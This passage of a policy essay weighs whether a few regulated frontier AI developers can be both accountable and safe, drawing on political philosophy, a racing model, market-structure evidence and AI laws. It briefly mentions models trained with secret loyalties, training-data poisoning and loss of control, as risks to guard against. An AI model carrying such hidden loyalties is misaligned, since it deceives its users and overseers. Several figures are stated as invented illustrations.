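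Pettit's standard is adequate protection of basic liberties, not perfect control. These liberties are the choices people need in order to live well in their society, such as speaking, associating and making contracts. Protection is adequate when people can look others in the eye without good reason to fear them or defer to them because of their power to interfere. A developer's unchecked power to shut a journalist out of tools needed for the job might fail this "eyeball test", but a small rise in the price of a chatbot would not.

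### Private control of necessities

Pettit holds that domination can arise between corporations and their consumers, but a company that merely refuses to serve people does not obviously interfere with them. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, considers drivers who give lifts to white hitchhikers but not to black ones. He finds the refusal objectionable but doubts that it interferes with the black hitchhikers' choice. A developer that turned a customer away could likewise argue that it had not interfered with the customer's choice.

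The defence is weaker when people cannot do without what the company sells. Rahman (2018), in *Infrastructural Regulation and the New Utilities*, argues that water, finance and internet access all raise the problem of how law can prevent "arbitrary and unaccountable control over basic infrastructure". He identifies infrastructure by three conditions: scale, necessity and vulnerability. Frontier AI clearly has scale. Whether it is a necessity depends on the user, since a hospital that has built its records system around one model needs it more than someone planning a holiday does. Rahman's examples include internet platforms but not frontier models, so applying his conditions to those models is an inference.

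Rahman's remedy draws on the history of public-utility regulation and combines regulatory oversight with two structural measures, firewalls and public options. Firewalls separate a company's infrastructure from its other businesses so that, for example, a developer could not use its control of a model to favour its own applications. Public options are services that the government provides alongside private ones. Rahman also wants regulators to be more democratically accountable to the public.

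Rahman's scheme gives premise 2 qualified support. He is willing to leave infrastructure in private hands and control it, but oversight is only one part of his scheme. A public option would give users an alternative even if only one private developer remained, so it would also change the market structure that the reconciling argument would leave concentrated.

### Who controls the controllers

A regulator that controls a developer has power of its own. Critics of Pettit argue that domination is therefore unavoidable. Gregory (2023) divides this objection into two problems: the state may dominate its citizens, and the majority that is supposed to control the state may dominate individuals.

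Pettit holds that citizens escape domination by the state because together they can vote, protest and, in an extreme case, overthrow it. Simpson replies that a majority strong enough to control a government is also strong enough to crush any individual citizen.

Simpson imagines a slave with three masters. No master can interfere with him alone, but any two can do so together. If one master wants to attack and the other two refuse, the slave clearly depends on the goodwill of those two. Simpson argues that the slave would not be free even if all three were kind, because only their goodwill would protect him and he would still be wise to flatter them. Pettit could reply that the masters have no joint power until they join forces, but then citizens who have not joined forces would have no power over the state either. Simpson concludes that freedom must depend partly on other people's civic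 virtue, which Pettit's theory was meant to avoid.

Kolodny made a related objection in a 2023 book that Pettit quotes at length. He argued that anyone able to check the state could harm a citizen merely by lifting the check and letting the state act as their instrument. Similarly, a regulator that can stop an AI developer from spying on its users can also allow or ask it to spy, and a few closely controlled developers might be more useful for this purpose than many independent ones.

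In reply, Lovett and Pettit deny that every group that might join forces already has power. They describe a woman who runs through a park each evening. Two of her neighbours would be willing to attack her, but neither knows this about the other and they have no obvious plan for acting together, so they do not dominate her. The white customers of a café in the American South in the early twentieth century did dominate a black visitor, because each knew the others would help throw the visitor out. Citizens can share this kind of understanding about resisting an abusive government without sharing one about attacking a random individual. Pettit compares them to drivers, who collectively avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no common plan for running down cyclists.

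This answer works well for the public at large but much less well for a regulator. Pettit's defence depends on distinguishing a team that can only carry out plans it already has, as citizens do at an election, from an organisation that can make new plans as circumstances change. His example of such an organisation is a local council, which would dominate residents if it had the power to discriminate against some of them. An AI regulator is much more like the council than the team.

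Citizens would therefore need protection from the regulator as well as from the developers. To protect people from the state in general, Pettit relies on laws that treat like cases alike, independent courts, elections and the right to contest decisions. He thinks people who lose should have good reason to believe it was "just tough luck", meaning that a properly working system would have reached the same result without any official hostility towards them. If the regulator refuses a start-up a licence, the start-up should be able to see that the same rules would have excluded anyone in its position.

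Lovett and Pettit also concede that a few masters might find it very easy to start working together, so the slave could have reason to fear them even before they do. They call this a risk of future domination, not domination itself. Four developers whose chief executives know one another could likewise coordinate more easily than forty. This gives a reason to prefer more firms, even though the number of firms at first seemed not to matter under their theory.

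### Unequal power under good control

Kolodny has a second objection, which would apply even if the controls worked perfectly. He calls worries about domination an "unstable amalgam" of concerns about protection from invasion and about social hierarchy. In his sense, person A can be person B's inferior because B has more power over third parties, even if B has no power over A.

In Kolodny's view, only individuals can be superior or inferior to one another, so the complaint would be against a developer's owners and executives, not the company. His view fits the campaigners' protest about "a handful of billionaires" better than Pettit's theory does. Even if an inspector prevented every abuse of customers, a founder might still have far more influence over laws and public debate than other citizens.

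Oversight could reduce this inequality without removing it. According to Pettit's summary, Kolodny thinks differences in power are less objectionable when they are brief, limited in scope or easy to escape. He also thinks officials need not be anyone's superiors if they act for impersonal reasons, answer to citizens and give them equal opportunity for influence. A private company's owners would struggle to meet these conditions unless the law also limited their political activity, as Roosevelt wanted.

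Pettit answers that domination and inferiority are separate wrongs, and that Kolodny's ideal makes a weaker case for legal protection. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit argues that if inferiority were the only problem, Torvald could solve it by being entirely well disposed towards Nora and regretting his power. On that view, a developer with similar attitudes might need no regulator. The two theories identify different faults in concentrated power, and premise 2 is more plausible as a claim about domination than about inequality.

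### When oversight lapses

Even good controls can fail, and anti-monopoly advocates have long valued dispersed power as protection that does not depend on a regulator. This is partly why Brandeis wanted to limit the size of companies, however well their owners behaved.

A small yearly risk of failure becomes large over time. Suppose a regulator has a 5 per cent chance of lapsing in any year, perhaps because of a hostile government or a lost budget. The chance of at least one lapse in twenty years is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If there were two such regulators and they failed independently, the chance of both lapsing in the same year would be 0.25 per cent, and the chance of that happening at least once in twenty years would be about 5 per cent. A second check can therefore help more than a modest improvement to the first, although these figures are invented and real regulators under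 one government would often fail together.

The second check need not be another developer. The Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, an essay on the power of AI companies, argues that freedom has depended on "power being answerable to more than one authority at a time", not on power being small. It cites the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. The arrangements that lasted tended to have several overlapping ways to monitor and enforce the rules, so the failure of one did not lead to widespread rule-breaking.

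A medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that use unsafe AI tools, an insurer could charge those practices more, and a public purchaser could reject AI products that fall below a professional standard. These checks would still operate if the main regulator failed to do its job. But they mostly govern how people use models, and the Cosmos Institute leaves the security of model weights and limits on dangerous capabilities to governments. In those areas, the extra checks would have to come from courts, legislatures or a second public agency. Multiple overseers may also demand different information and apply different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes.

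Lovett and Pettit accept much of this. They say that citizens may be unable to resist a government that intimidates them, or unwilling to if they have lost interest in politics, and they praise the tradition of putting government powers in many hands. Their case for tolerating concentrated private power when it is controlled therefore depends on public power being dispersed.

### Four cases compared

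Four simplified cases help separate the effect of oversight from the effect of the number of firms. Ordinary courts operate in all four, and an "overseen" developer also answers to a public regulator that can demand records, impose fines and stop projects. The entries are judgements based on the theories above, not findings about actual markets.

| Case | Who can demand reasons? | Who can impose consequences? | Can users leave? | What if the overseer fails? |
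|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overseen developer | The regulator, and courts in a lawsuit | The regulator and courts, but closing the only supplier hurts its users | Only to a public option, if one exists | Users have only the courts |
| Four overseen developers | The regulator, which can compare their answers, and courts | The regulator and courts; three suppliers remain if one closes | Yes, if switching is affordable | Users have the courts and three other suppliers |
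| Four developers without oversight | Courts in a lawsuit | Courts, and customers who leave | Yes, though all four may offer similar terms | There is no overseer to fail |
| Forty developers without oversight | Courts in a lawsuit | Courts, and customers who leave | Yes, more easily | There is no overseer to fail |

Four overseen developers do better than one on every question. A regulator that supervises only one developer can't compare that developer's explanations with another's. It would also struggle to impose its harshest penalty, closing the company, because that would take the service away from everyone. The developer knows this, so the regulator may have less power in practice than it has formally. A public option would make the penalty easier to impose and give users an alternative, but it would have to be good enough for people to use.

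Without oversight, going from four developers to forty mainly helps customers. They can switch more easily, the companies find it harder to collude, and each company has less power over its buyers. But it doesn't make the companies explain themselves, so forty developers are no more accountable in Bovens's sense than four.

Having more developers also does little for people who are not customers. Suppose a criminal uses a model to imitate a woman's voice and defraud her parents. She never chose the developer, so she cannot punish it by leaving. She needs a forum that will hear her complaint and can act on it, and adding developers does not create one.

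Four developers with a working regulator are more accountable than forty unsupervised ones, and outsiders have more protection. If the regulator stops working, customers would probably be safer with forty developers. The better arrangement depends on how often regulators fail and on whether the worst harms fall on customers or outsiders.

### What would make premise 2 true

Premise 2 is true only of arrangements that meet demanding conditions. An overseer must be able to compel explanations and stop a dangerous project in advance, without the developer's consent. People affected by the developer's decisions, including those who aren't its customers, must be able to bring complaints and challenge the overseer. The overseer must answer to courts and elected representatives. If the overseer fails, people need some other protection, such as a second public authority, a rival supplier or a public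 option.

These conditions allow for a few developers, but they give a reason to prefer several to one. They address only domination, so someone who objects to a small group of owners having much more influence than everyone else could accept all the conditions and still reject premise 2, unless the scheme also limited what those owners could do with their wealth and position.

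## Whether safety calls for few developers

Premise 2 is compatible with having a few overseen developers but gives no reason to want only a few. That reason has to come from premise 3, that a small number of frontier developers is safer than a large one.

The case for having few developers rests on four claims: that fewer companies would race each other less, give thieves fewer places to steal a model from, reach agreements more easily, and be easier for inspectors to watch closely. A simple mathematical model supports the claim about racing.

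### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

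A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with zero enmity doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Taking the win from a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1 in n chance of winning, where n is the number of teams, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail. This costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

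s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, doubling the number of teams halves the level of safety. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

The effect of extra teams also depends on what the teams know. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to teams with an enmity of 0.5. A high μ means differences in skill matter more than the speed a team can gain by skipping precautions.

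| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams make the race safer in one case, when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Armstrong and colleagues thought that dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and they recommended encouraging teams to merge.

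When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader takes precautions only in proportion to its lead. More teams usually mean a closer runner-up, so the leader takes more risk. This case probably fits frontier developers best, because they publish test scores and outsiders rank their models, although they know less about rivals' unreleased models. The model therefore supports premise 3 for an industry like today's.

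In the formula above, halving the enmity between teams reduces the risk as much as halving their number. Companies that trusted one another, or shared in one another's success, could take more care without any of them leaving the market.

Much here depends on the assumptions that precautions always slow a team down and that each team sets its own safety level. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, gives reasons to doubt the first. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Competing developers may look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. Hadshar and Davidson are unsure whether these "races to the top" outweigh the races to the bottom.

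Hadshar and Davidson are also unsure how pooling Western developers' computing power would affect the race with China. It might give those developers a longer lead and let them slow down later, but China might pool its own resources in response, which could intensify the race. Hadshar and Davidson compare one project with several, so their doubts apply less directly to a choice between four developers and forty.

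### Theft, agreements and monitoring

Every developer with a dangerous model is another target for thieves. Suppose each of three developers has a 5 per cent chance of having its model's weights stolen in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent.

However, a single developer's risk might not stay at 5 per cent. Forethought points out that one large project might attract more serious attacks, and attract them before its defences were ready. It might also have more staff and buildings to protect. If this raised its yearly risk to 14 per cent, merging the three developers would not reduce the risk. A government could also provide strong security to several companies or require it of them, so theft is a reason to have few developers mainly if there is too little good security for several companies.

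Agreements are easier in a small group because fewer pairs of companies have to trust one another. Four companies form six pairs, while twelve form 66. But a small group can also agree on things that harm the public. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, warn that developers might evaluate one another's models and agree to be lenient. They welcome cooperation that prevents a race to release unsafe models, and want competition authorities to explain which safety agreements they would allow.

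The claim that fewer developers are easier to monitor is more straightforward. An agency that inspects four companies can learn how each one trains and tests its models, and it has fewer places to look for a secret project. How much this matters depends on how many inspectors the agency has.

### What a small field could make worse

The fragility that worries anti-monopoly advocates is also a safety problem. Vipra and Korinek note that an attacker who tampers with the training data of a widely used model might affect every product built on it.

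When there are few developers, there are also fewer outsiders able to find mistakes. A rival's engineers know what to look for and have a motive to report it. Forethought is particularly worried about secret loyalties, in which someone trains a model to serve one person or group while it appears to serve everyone. Such a model would be harder to detect with fewer independent experts. Government inspectors could do some of this work if they had enough access and skill.

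Some kinds of safety research require access to a model's weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute. If the only remaining developers kept their weights private, outside researchers could not do this work on those developers' models.

Concentration could even bring dangerous capabilities sooner. Vipra and Korinek argue that a few companies earning monopoly profits would have more money for training than many companies with thin margins. They would also have more money for lobbying, which could weaken the enforcement of safety rules. Vipra and Korinek say that a monopoly run by a responsible developer would be preferable to breakneck competition, but they doubt that a company's promise to put safety first would survive its need for profit.

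Hadshar and Davidson worry most that a single AI project could help a small group seize permanent control of a country. They tentatively conclude that merging all Western AI development into one project would do more harm than good, but stress that the answer is very unclear. They also put the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10 per cent. Someone who thought this catastrophe much more likely, and expected a merger to prevent it, could agree with them about the political risk and still favour a merger.

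Vipra and Korinek recommend high safety standards, enforced much as governments regulate public utilities, in a market that newcomers can still enter. They say explicitly that regulators should not decide how many companies there are. They therefore support strict oversight of a few developers if the market produces only a few, but they do not endorse premise 3.

### Whether the market tends to few firms by itself

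A government would not need to limit the number of developers if the industry became concentrated anyway. Vipra and Korinek think the market for frontier models tends strongly toward concentration. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, while each answer from a trained model costs very little. A company can also adapt one model to many uses, from planning holidays to checking code. Early leaders secure the scarce chips, data and engineers that a newcomer would need.

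If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, the condition for a natural monopoly is

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where Q = Q₁ + Q₂

If each firm pays a fixed cost F to train its model and c per answer, Q answers cost F + cQ with one firm and 2F + cQ with two. The second training run is wasted if both models do the same job. Vipra and Korinek still think the market may be large enough for more than one frontier developer, and they expect intense competition among companies slightly behind the frontier.

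Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that a fixed cost should be compared with the size of the market. They use rough figures for OpenAI: $1 billion to train a leading model, $5 billion a year to run its models, and more than $13 billion in yearly revenue. On those figures, revenue exceeds running costs by about $8 billion a year, enough to pay for eight training runs.

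That last calculation is not theirs, and it favors their case. Competition would lower prices, and the final training run is only part of a developer's costs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that most of AI companies' spending on computing goes to experiments. If the full fixed cost were $4 billion, the same revenue would support only two companies.

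Goldstein and Salib rely more on how cheaply companies can follow the leading developer. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. They also point out that each further improvement takes disproportionately more computing power, so a company can save a lot by accepting a slightly weaker model. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, said in late 2024 that it had trained its V3 model for just over $5 million. V3 was far better than GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, and only slightly behind OpenAI's best model at the time. Critics objected that the figure left out research costs, and Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's published figure does too.

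They conclude that a frontier developer can charge monopoly prices for only about six months before cheaper models catch up. Falling training costs alone cannot explain such a short lead. If costs halve every eight months, they fall by only about 40 per cent in six months, so followers must also accept weaker models or copy the leaders' methods.

The two sides also disagree about user data, which Narechania and Sitaraman count among an early leader's advantages. Goldstein and Salib say that recent progress depends mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. A company doing this needs good problems and simulated environments more than it needs customers. They concede that user data could become important again when companies train models for jobs such as an electrician's, where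 AI might have to learn by directing people at work.

Korinek later accepted that competition was fierce. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, in which he summarises further work with Vipra, counts 14 companies that had surpassed the original GPT-4 by October 2024. But he still warns that the market could tip towards a monopoly, for example if the leading developer used its AI to speed up research on the next model and so got further ahead each time. Rivals would then find it harder to keep up as the technology advanced, and the history of cheap imitation would be a poor guide to the future.

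### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are a good test of Goldstein and Salib's claim. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of capability, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Most of the other measurements in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* appear below, along with AISI's result for cyberattack skills.

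| Test | Date | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's overall index | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch's overall index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI's cyber tests | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch's furniture-assembly test | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch's cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The estimate of six months is therefore about right, although public tests may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on those with private questions. The lag also changes over time. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes cycles in which a frontier company makes an advance, then loses its lead as others learn to copy it.

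The followers could fall further behind. Many of them have about a tenth of the leaders' computing power. Epoch AI thinks they can make up part of the difference by training on the outputs of frontier models, but probably not all of it. Frontier companies could also keep their best models to themselves or sell them only to selected customers, which would leave followers with fewer outputs to train on.

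This evidence gives some support to both sides of the natural-monopoly debate, because a few companies lead while several others follow closely. For safety, the followers matter as much as the leaders, because a model that can help someone attack a hospital's computers is just as dangerous when a better model exists. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. Having only a few leading companies preserves that time, but it doesn't limit a dangerous capability to those companies for long.

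### Entry restrictions and the safety floor

If Vipra and Korinek are right about the frontier, there will be few leading developers whatever safety policy a government adopts. The argument that accountability can reconcile the two aims is then most persuasive, because anti-monopoly advocates would be accepting concentration they could not easily prevent. Brandeis and Wilson made a similar exception for gas and railways.

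If Goldstein and Salib are right, companies will keep arriving near the frontier unless something stops them. Keeping the number small would require restricting entry, such as by capping licences or banning the publication of weights. Such a restriction would create the kind of government-made monopoly that Wilson feared, and it is the measure anti-monopoly advocates have most reason to oppose. It would also have to work across borders. Z.ai, DeepSeek and several other leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so an American licensing rule would not stop them from training models.

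Goldstein and Salib do not say whether safety could justify limiting AI development to a few firms. They support regulating AI's dangers but treat existential risk as separate from market power. They object to utility-style control of prices and quality because they expect it to slow innovation.

The racing model suggests that a safety floor, a minimum level of safety that a regulator enforces on every team, would achieve most of the risk reduction that comes from having fewer developers. Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its own level of safety, but a floor is easy to add to their model. When no team knows anyone's capability, enmity is 0.5 and μ = 1, five teams would choose a safety level of 0.4, which gives a 60 per cent chance of disaster. A floor of 0.95 would lower that chance to 5 per cent. Two teams would choose complete safety with or without the floor. Reducing the field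 from five teams to two therefore lowers the risk by 60 percentage points without a floor, but by only 5 points with one.

If the regulator cannot enforce a floor, limiting the field to two teams may help, but the chance of disaster is still 42 per cent if they know each other's capability. Both teams also remain free to decide how much danger everyone else faces, so they are not accountable in the sense premise 2 requires.

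The reconciling argument therefore faces a dilemma, though none of these works states it. If overseers can make developers meet a high safety standard, the danger of racing gives little reason to limit their number. If they cannot, a few developers are not accountable on safety, and the scheme lacks the oversight meant to justify it. Forethought comes close to the first point when it suggests that regulation could reduce racing among several developers, though it adds that good regulation is hard in such a new field.

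A supporter could reply that the racing model includes only the winner's mistakes, whereas every company that trains powerful models may add some risk, even if it meets the standard. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for slowing AI development, considers a legal limit on the existential risk each company may create. Its example uses three frontier companies and a risk of roughly 1 per cent a month. If each company runs that risk independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a month is about 3 per cent with three companies and 6 per cent with six.

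The number of developers matters when the remaining risk from each one is high. A regulator could halve each company's risk limit whenever the number of companies doubled, but the companies might be unable to meet the new limit. If oversight reduced each company's monthly risk to one in a million, having six companies instead of three would add very little total risk. The argument for few developers is therefore strongest when the safety standard still permits high risk, and in that case many people would object to letting even three companies continue.

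### When inspectors are scarce

The best reply to the dilemma is that how well overseers can enforce a standard depends partly on how many companies they have to watch. The AI Futures Project wants independent risk assessors to have the same access to a company as its employees have. Few people have the skills for this work, and the companies want to hire many of them.

Suppose a country has 60 qualified inspectors, and each developer has one dangerous flaw a year that its own staff miss. Each inspector assigned to a developer has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the flaw. If each developer has k inspectors, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9ᵏ.

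| Developers | Inspectors at each | Chance of missing a flaw | Flaws missed per year, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 21% | 0.8 |
| 12 | 5 | 59% | 7.1 |
| 12, after the country trains 120 more inspectors | 15 | 21% | 2.5 |

With the same 60 inspectors, tripling the number of developers from four to twelve increases the missed flaws almost ninefold. Oversight exists in both cases, but it is much better with four developers. This avoids the dilemma, because the country can so far enforce a high standard only on a few developers.

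The example assumes that each company has one flaw, whatever its size. If four companies together trained as many models as twelve would have, they might produce just as many flaws. Inspectors would then save only the time it takes to learn how each extra company works, so having fewer companies would still help, but less than the example suggests.

Inspectors' limited capacity justifies licensing no more developers than they can examine properly, and raising that limit as the country trains more inspectors. This differs from the limit premise 3 suggests, because it gives no reason to prefer four developers permanently. If an inspector costs $500,000 a year, the extra 120 in the example would cost $60 million a year, less than half of one per cent of the $13 billion in revenue that Goldstein and Salib give for OpenAI alone. A levy on developers could easily cover that, although inspectors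 would still need time to gain experience.

Anti-monopoly advocates might accept a temporary limit of this kind more readily than a fixed cap, provided the government was required to expand the inspectorate and admit qualified newcomers. But the licensed companies would have a reason to lobby against hiring more inspectors, because they would profit as long as a shortage kept their rivals out.

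## The duties a few overseen developers would owe

Inspectors can enforce only the duties that a law sets, so whether public institutions can hold a few developers to account depends on what the law requires those developers to do. A frontier developer has at least five kinds of power over other people. It decides how much danger its models create, what customers pay, who may use the models, how much it spends on influencing government, and how fast it develops the technology.

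Most proposals deal with only one or two of these powers. Public-utility law mainly limits power over price and access, and safety regulation mainly limits power over risk. Some politicians would instead change who runs the companies, which could affect all five.

### Public-utility duties

Governments have long imposed public-utility duties on railways, telephone companies and electricity suppliers. These include serving all customers on equal terms, charging approved prices and staying out of certain businesses. Narechania and Sitaraman explain how several of these duties could apply to AI.

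The AI Now Institute wants to apply structural separation to AI. American law has used it since at least the Hepburn Act of 1906, which, with one exception, stopped railways from carrying goods for companies in which they had a stake. A railway that owned a coal mine could no longer give its own coal better service than a competitor's. If cloud companies were barred from making models and applications, they would sell computing power much as electricity companies sell electricity, and no developer would have to rent computers from a rival. Separation limits power over access, but a separated company can still turn a customer away or quote an unaffordable price.

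Equal-access rules fill that gap by requiring a company to serve everyone, with limited exceptions, and to treat similar customers alike. American regulators used to make railways and telephone companies file their prices, called tariffs, and charge exactly those prices. Narechania and Sitaraman would consider such rules for chip makers while chips are scarce, for cloud companies, and for foundation models. A developer would then publish one price list for its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model.

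Equal prices do not always produce fair competition. Suppose a developer spends $2 to answer each request and charges everyone $10, including its own applications division. The division sells an application for $9 per request. A rival that pays $10 and matches that price loses $1 on every request, even if it has no other costs. The developer still earns $7, because the $10 its division pays never leaves the company. To prevent this, a regulator would have to separate the two businesses or control the gap between the two prices.

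Interoperability rules require competing systems to work together. When regulators made telephone companies connect their networks, a customer of the smallest company could call everyone, and the largest company lost much of its advantage. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a common API, so that an application maker could switch from an OpenAI model to a Google one without rewriting its software. They also suggest federated learning, in which several companies train one shared model while each keeps its own data. Both measures would limit a developer's power over access, because customers could leave more easily and rivals would not need a huge store of data. But federated learning would pass any fault in the shared model to every company that used it.

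Price regulation goes further than equal pricing, because the regulator sets the price. It is meant to stop a dominant company from selling less and charging more, while still giving investors a reasonable return. Of these duties, it most directly limits power over price, and its side effects matter most for safety.

### How price regulation could reward buying chips

Regulators have traditionally let a utility charge enough to cover its running costs and earn a fair return on its investment:

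allowed revenue = running costs + s × K

Here K is the value of the equipment and buildings that the regulator has approved, and s is the rate of return it allows on them. Running costs include wages, electricity and the yearly fall in the value of the equipment. If investors charge the company a rate r for capital, its profit above that cost is (s − r) × K.

Suppose capital costs 6 per cent a year and the regulator allows a return of 8 per cent. Each extra $100 million of approved investment then earns the company $8 million a year and costs it $6 million, leaving $2 million. The company therefore has a reason to keep investing even when customers gain little.

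Economists call this the Averch-Johnson effect, after Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson, who analysed it in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962). In their model, an unregulated company invests until the last dollar of capital brings in r. A regulated one continues until the last dollar brings in only

r − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how tightly the limit on profits binds. With the rates above and λ = 0.5, this comes to 4 per cent. The company makes investments that cost 6 cents a year per dollar and bring in 4, because each one also raises the profit it may earn on everything else.

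A frontier developer could often choose between buying more computing power and using what it has more efficiently. Suppose it can improve a model equally well with $1 billion of new chips or with a team of engineers who cost $50 million a year. Ignoring electricity and wear, the chips cost $60 million a year to finance, so the engineers are cheaper. Under price regulation, the developer can charge customers enough to cover the engineers' pay but earns no profit on it. If it buys the chips, it can charge $80 million a year and keep $20 million above cost. It therefore buys the chips, and customers pay $80 million a year for an improvement that could have cost them $50 million.

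In the electricity industry, this effect leads to expensive power stations. In frontier AI, extra computing power also speeds up the development of more capable models, so a rule meant to protect customers could work against anyone who wants development to slow down.

A regulator could reduce the effect by setting s close to r, or by refusing to approve unnecessary chips if it could identify them. It could also fix a price for several years and let the company keep whatever it saves. Brandeis's plan for Boston gas similarly rewarded the company for lower prices rather than larger investments. But a developer can also save money by testing its models less, so a price cap would need to come with a strict safety standard. Strong competition among several developers would also weaken the effect, because customers might refuse to pay the full price the regulator allowed.

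### Whether AI prices need a regulator

Goldstein and Salib oppose price and quality regulation even if AI turns out to be a natural monopoly. A regulator that sets quality standards for a protected company, or asks companies to bid for the right to serve the market, has to decide in advance what a good product looks like. Goldstein and Salib think nobody can do that for AI, because leading experts disagree about how to make progress. In their view, many companies have to make large bets, most of which will fail.

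Goldstein and Salib also argue that some market power encourages innovation. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt showed that companies innovate most when they face enough competition to spur them but can still profit from a success. Patents work on the same principle by rewarding inventors with a temporary monopoly. Goldstein and Salib think today's market may be close to this ideal, because about four frontier companies earn extra profits until followers catch up. They advise doing "nothing, at least for now" about a natural monopoly in AI.

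Their argument is persuasive for a market that followers can enter, but weaker for the market that the reconciling argument might create, which they do not discuss. If a government limited licences for safety reasons, the followers that now keep high prices temporary could disappear, and the licensed companies could charge high prices for years. A government that restricts entry therefore has a stronger reason to regulate prices, and must then deal with the incentive to buy too many chips.

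A public option could put pressure on prices without a regulator setting them. Narechania and Sitaraman cite a supercomputer that the Japanese government was building for AI companies. They warn that a similar American scheme, the National AI Research Resource, would strengthen the dominant cloud companies if it merely paid them for computing time. Goldstein and Salib accept that a public option fits their analysis better than price control, but doubt it would help much when private investors are already spending so heavily.

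### What the law already requires

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that limit developers' power to decide how to handle risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they test for severe risks and respond to them. They must also protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

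New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost them up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and it requires yearly independent audits of large developers beginning in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that no other state had required such audits.

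The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*).

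The penalties differ greatly in size. Goldstein and Salib put OpenAI's yearly revenue at $13 billion. A $1 million fine would equal about 40 minutes of that revenue, while a fine of 3 per cent would be $390 million.

California and New York require developers to explain what they do, but not to get permission before releasing a model. The European Commission can go further and take a model off the market. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while those that became law matched what the industry was already doing.

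### Three designs for a federal law

Congress has not agreed on a national law, and Trump still opposed regulation in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). But two frontier developers and an advocacy group have published detailed designs for such a law.

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026) would require developers that meet its thresholds to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to publish a risk report every six months, report critical incidents within 15 days, and let an independent evaluator examine their most capable models. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

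Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block or deter dangerous releases, but it offers a range of options. An agency might forbid new releases by a developer that had skipped its tests, denied the evaluator enough time or access, or deployed models that the evaluator thought could cause a catastrophe. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use.

Some of the optional safeguards against abuse would weaken this power a lot. One would make the agency go to court for every remedy. Another would forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk, so if its scientists thought a model dangerous but the developer and its evaluator disagreed, the agency could do nothing as long as the paperwork was in order.

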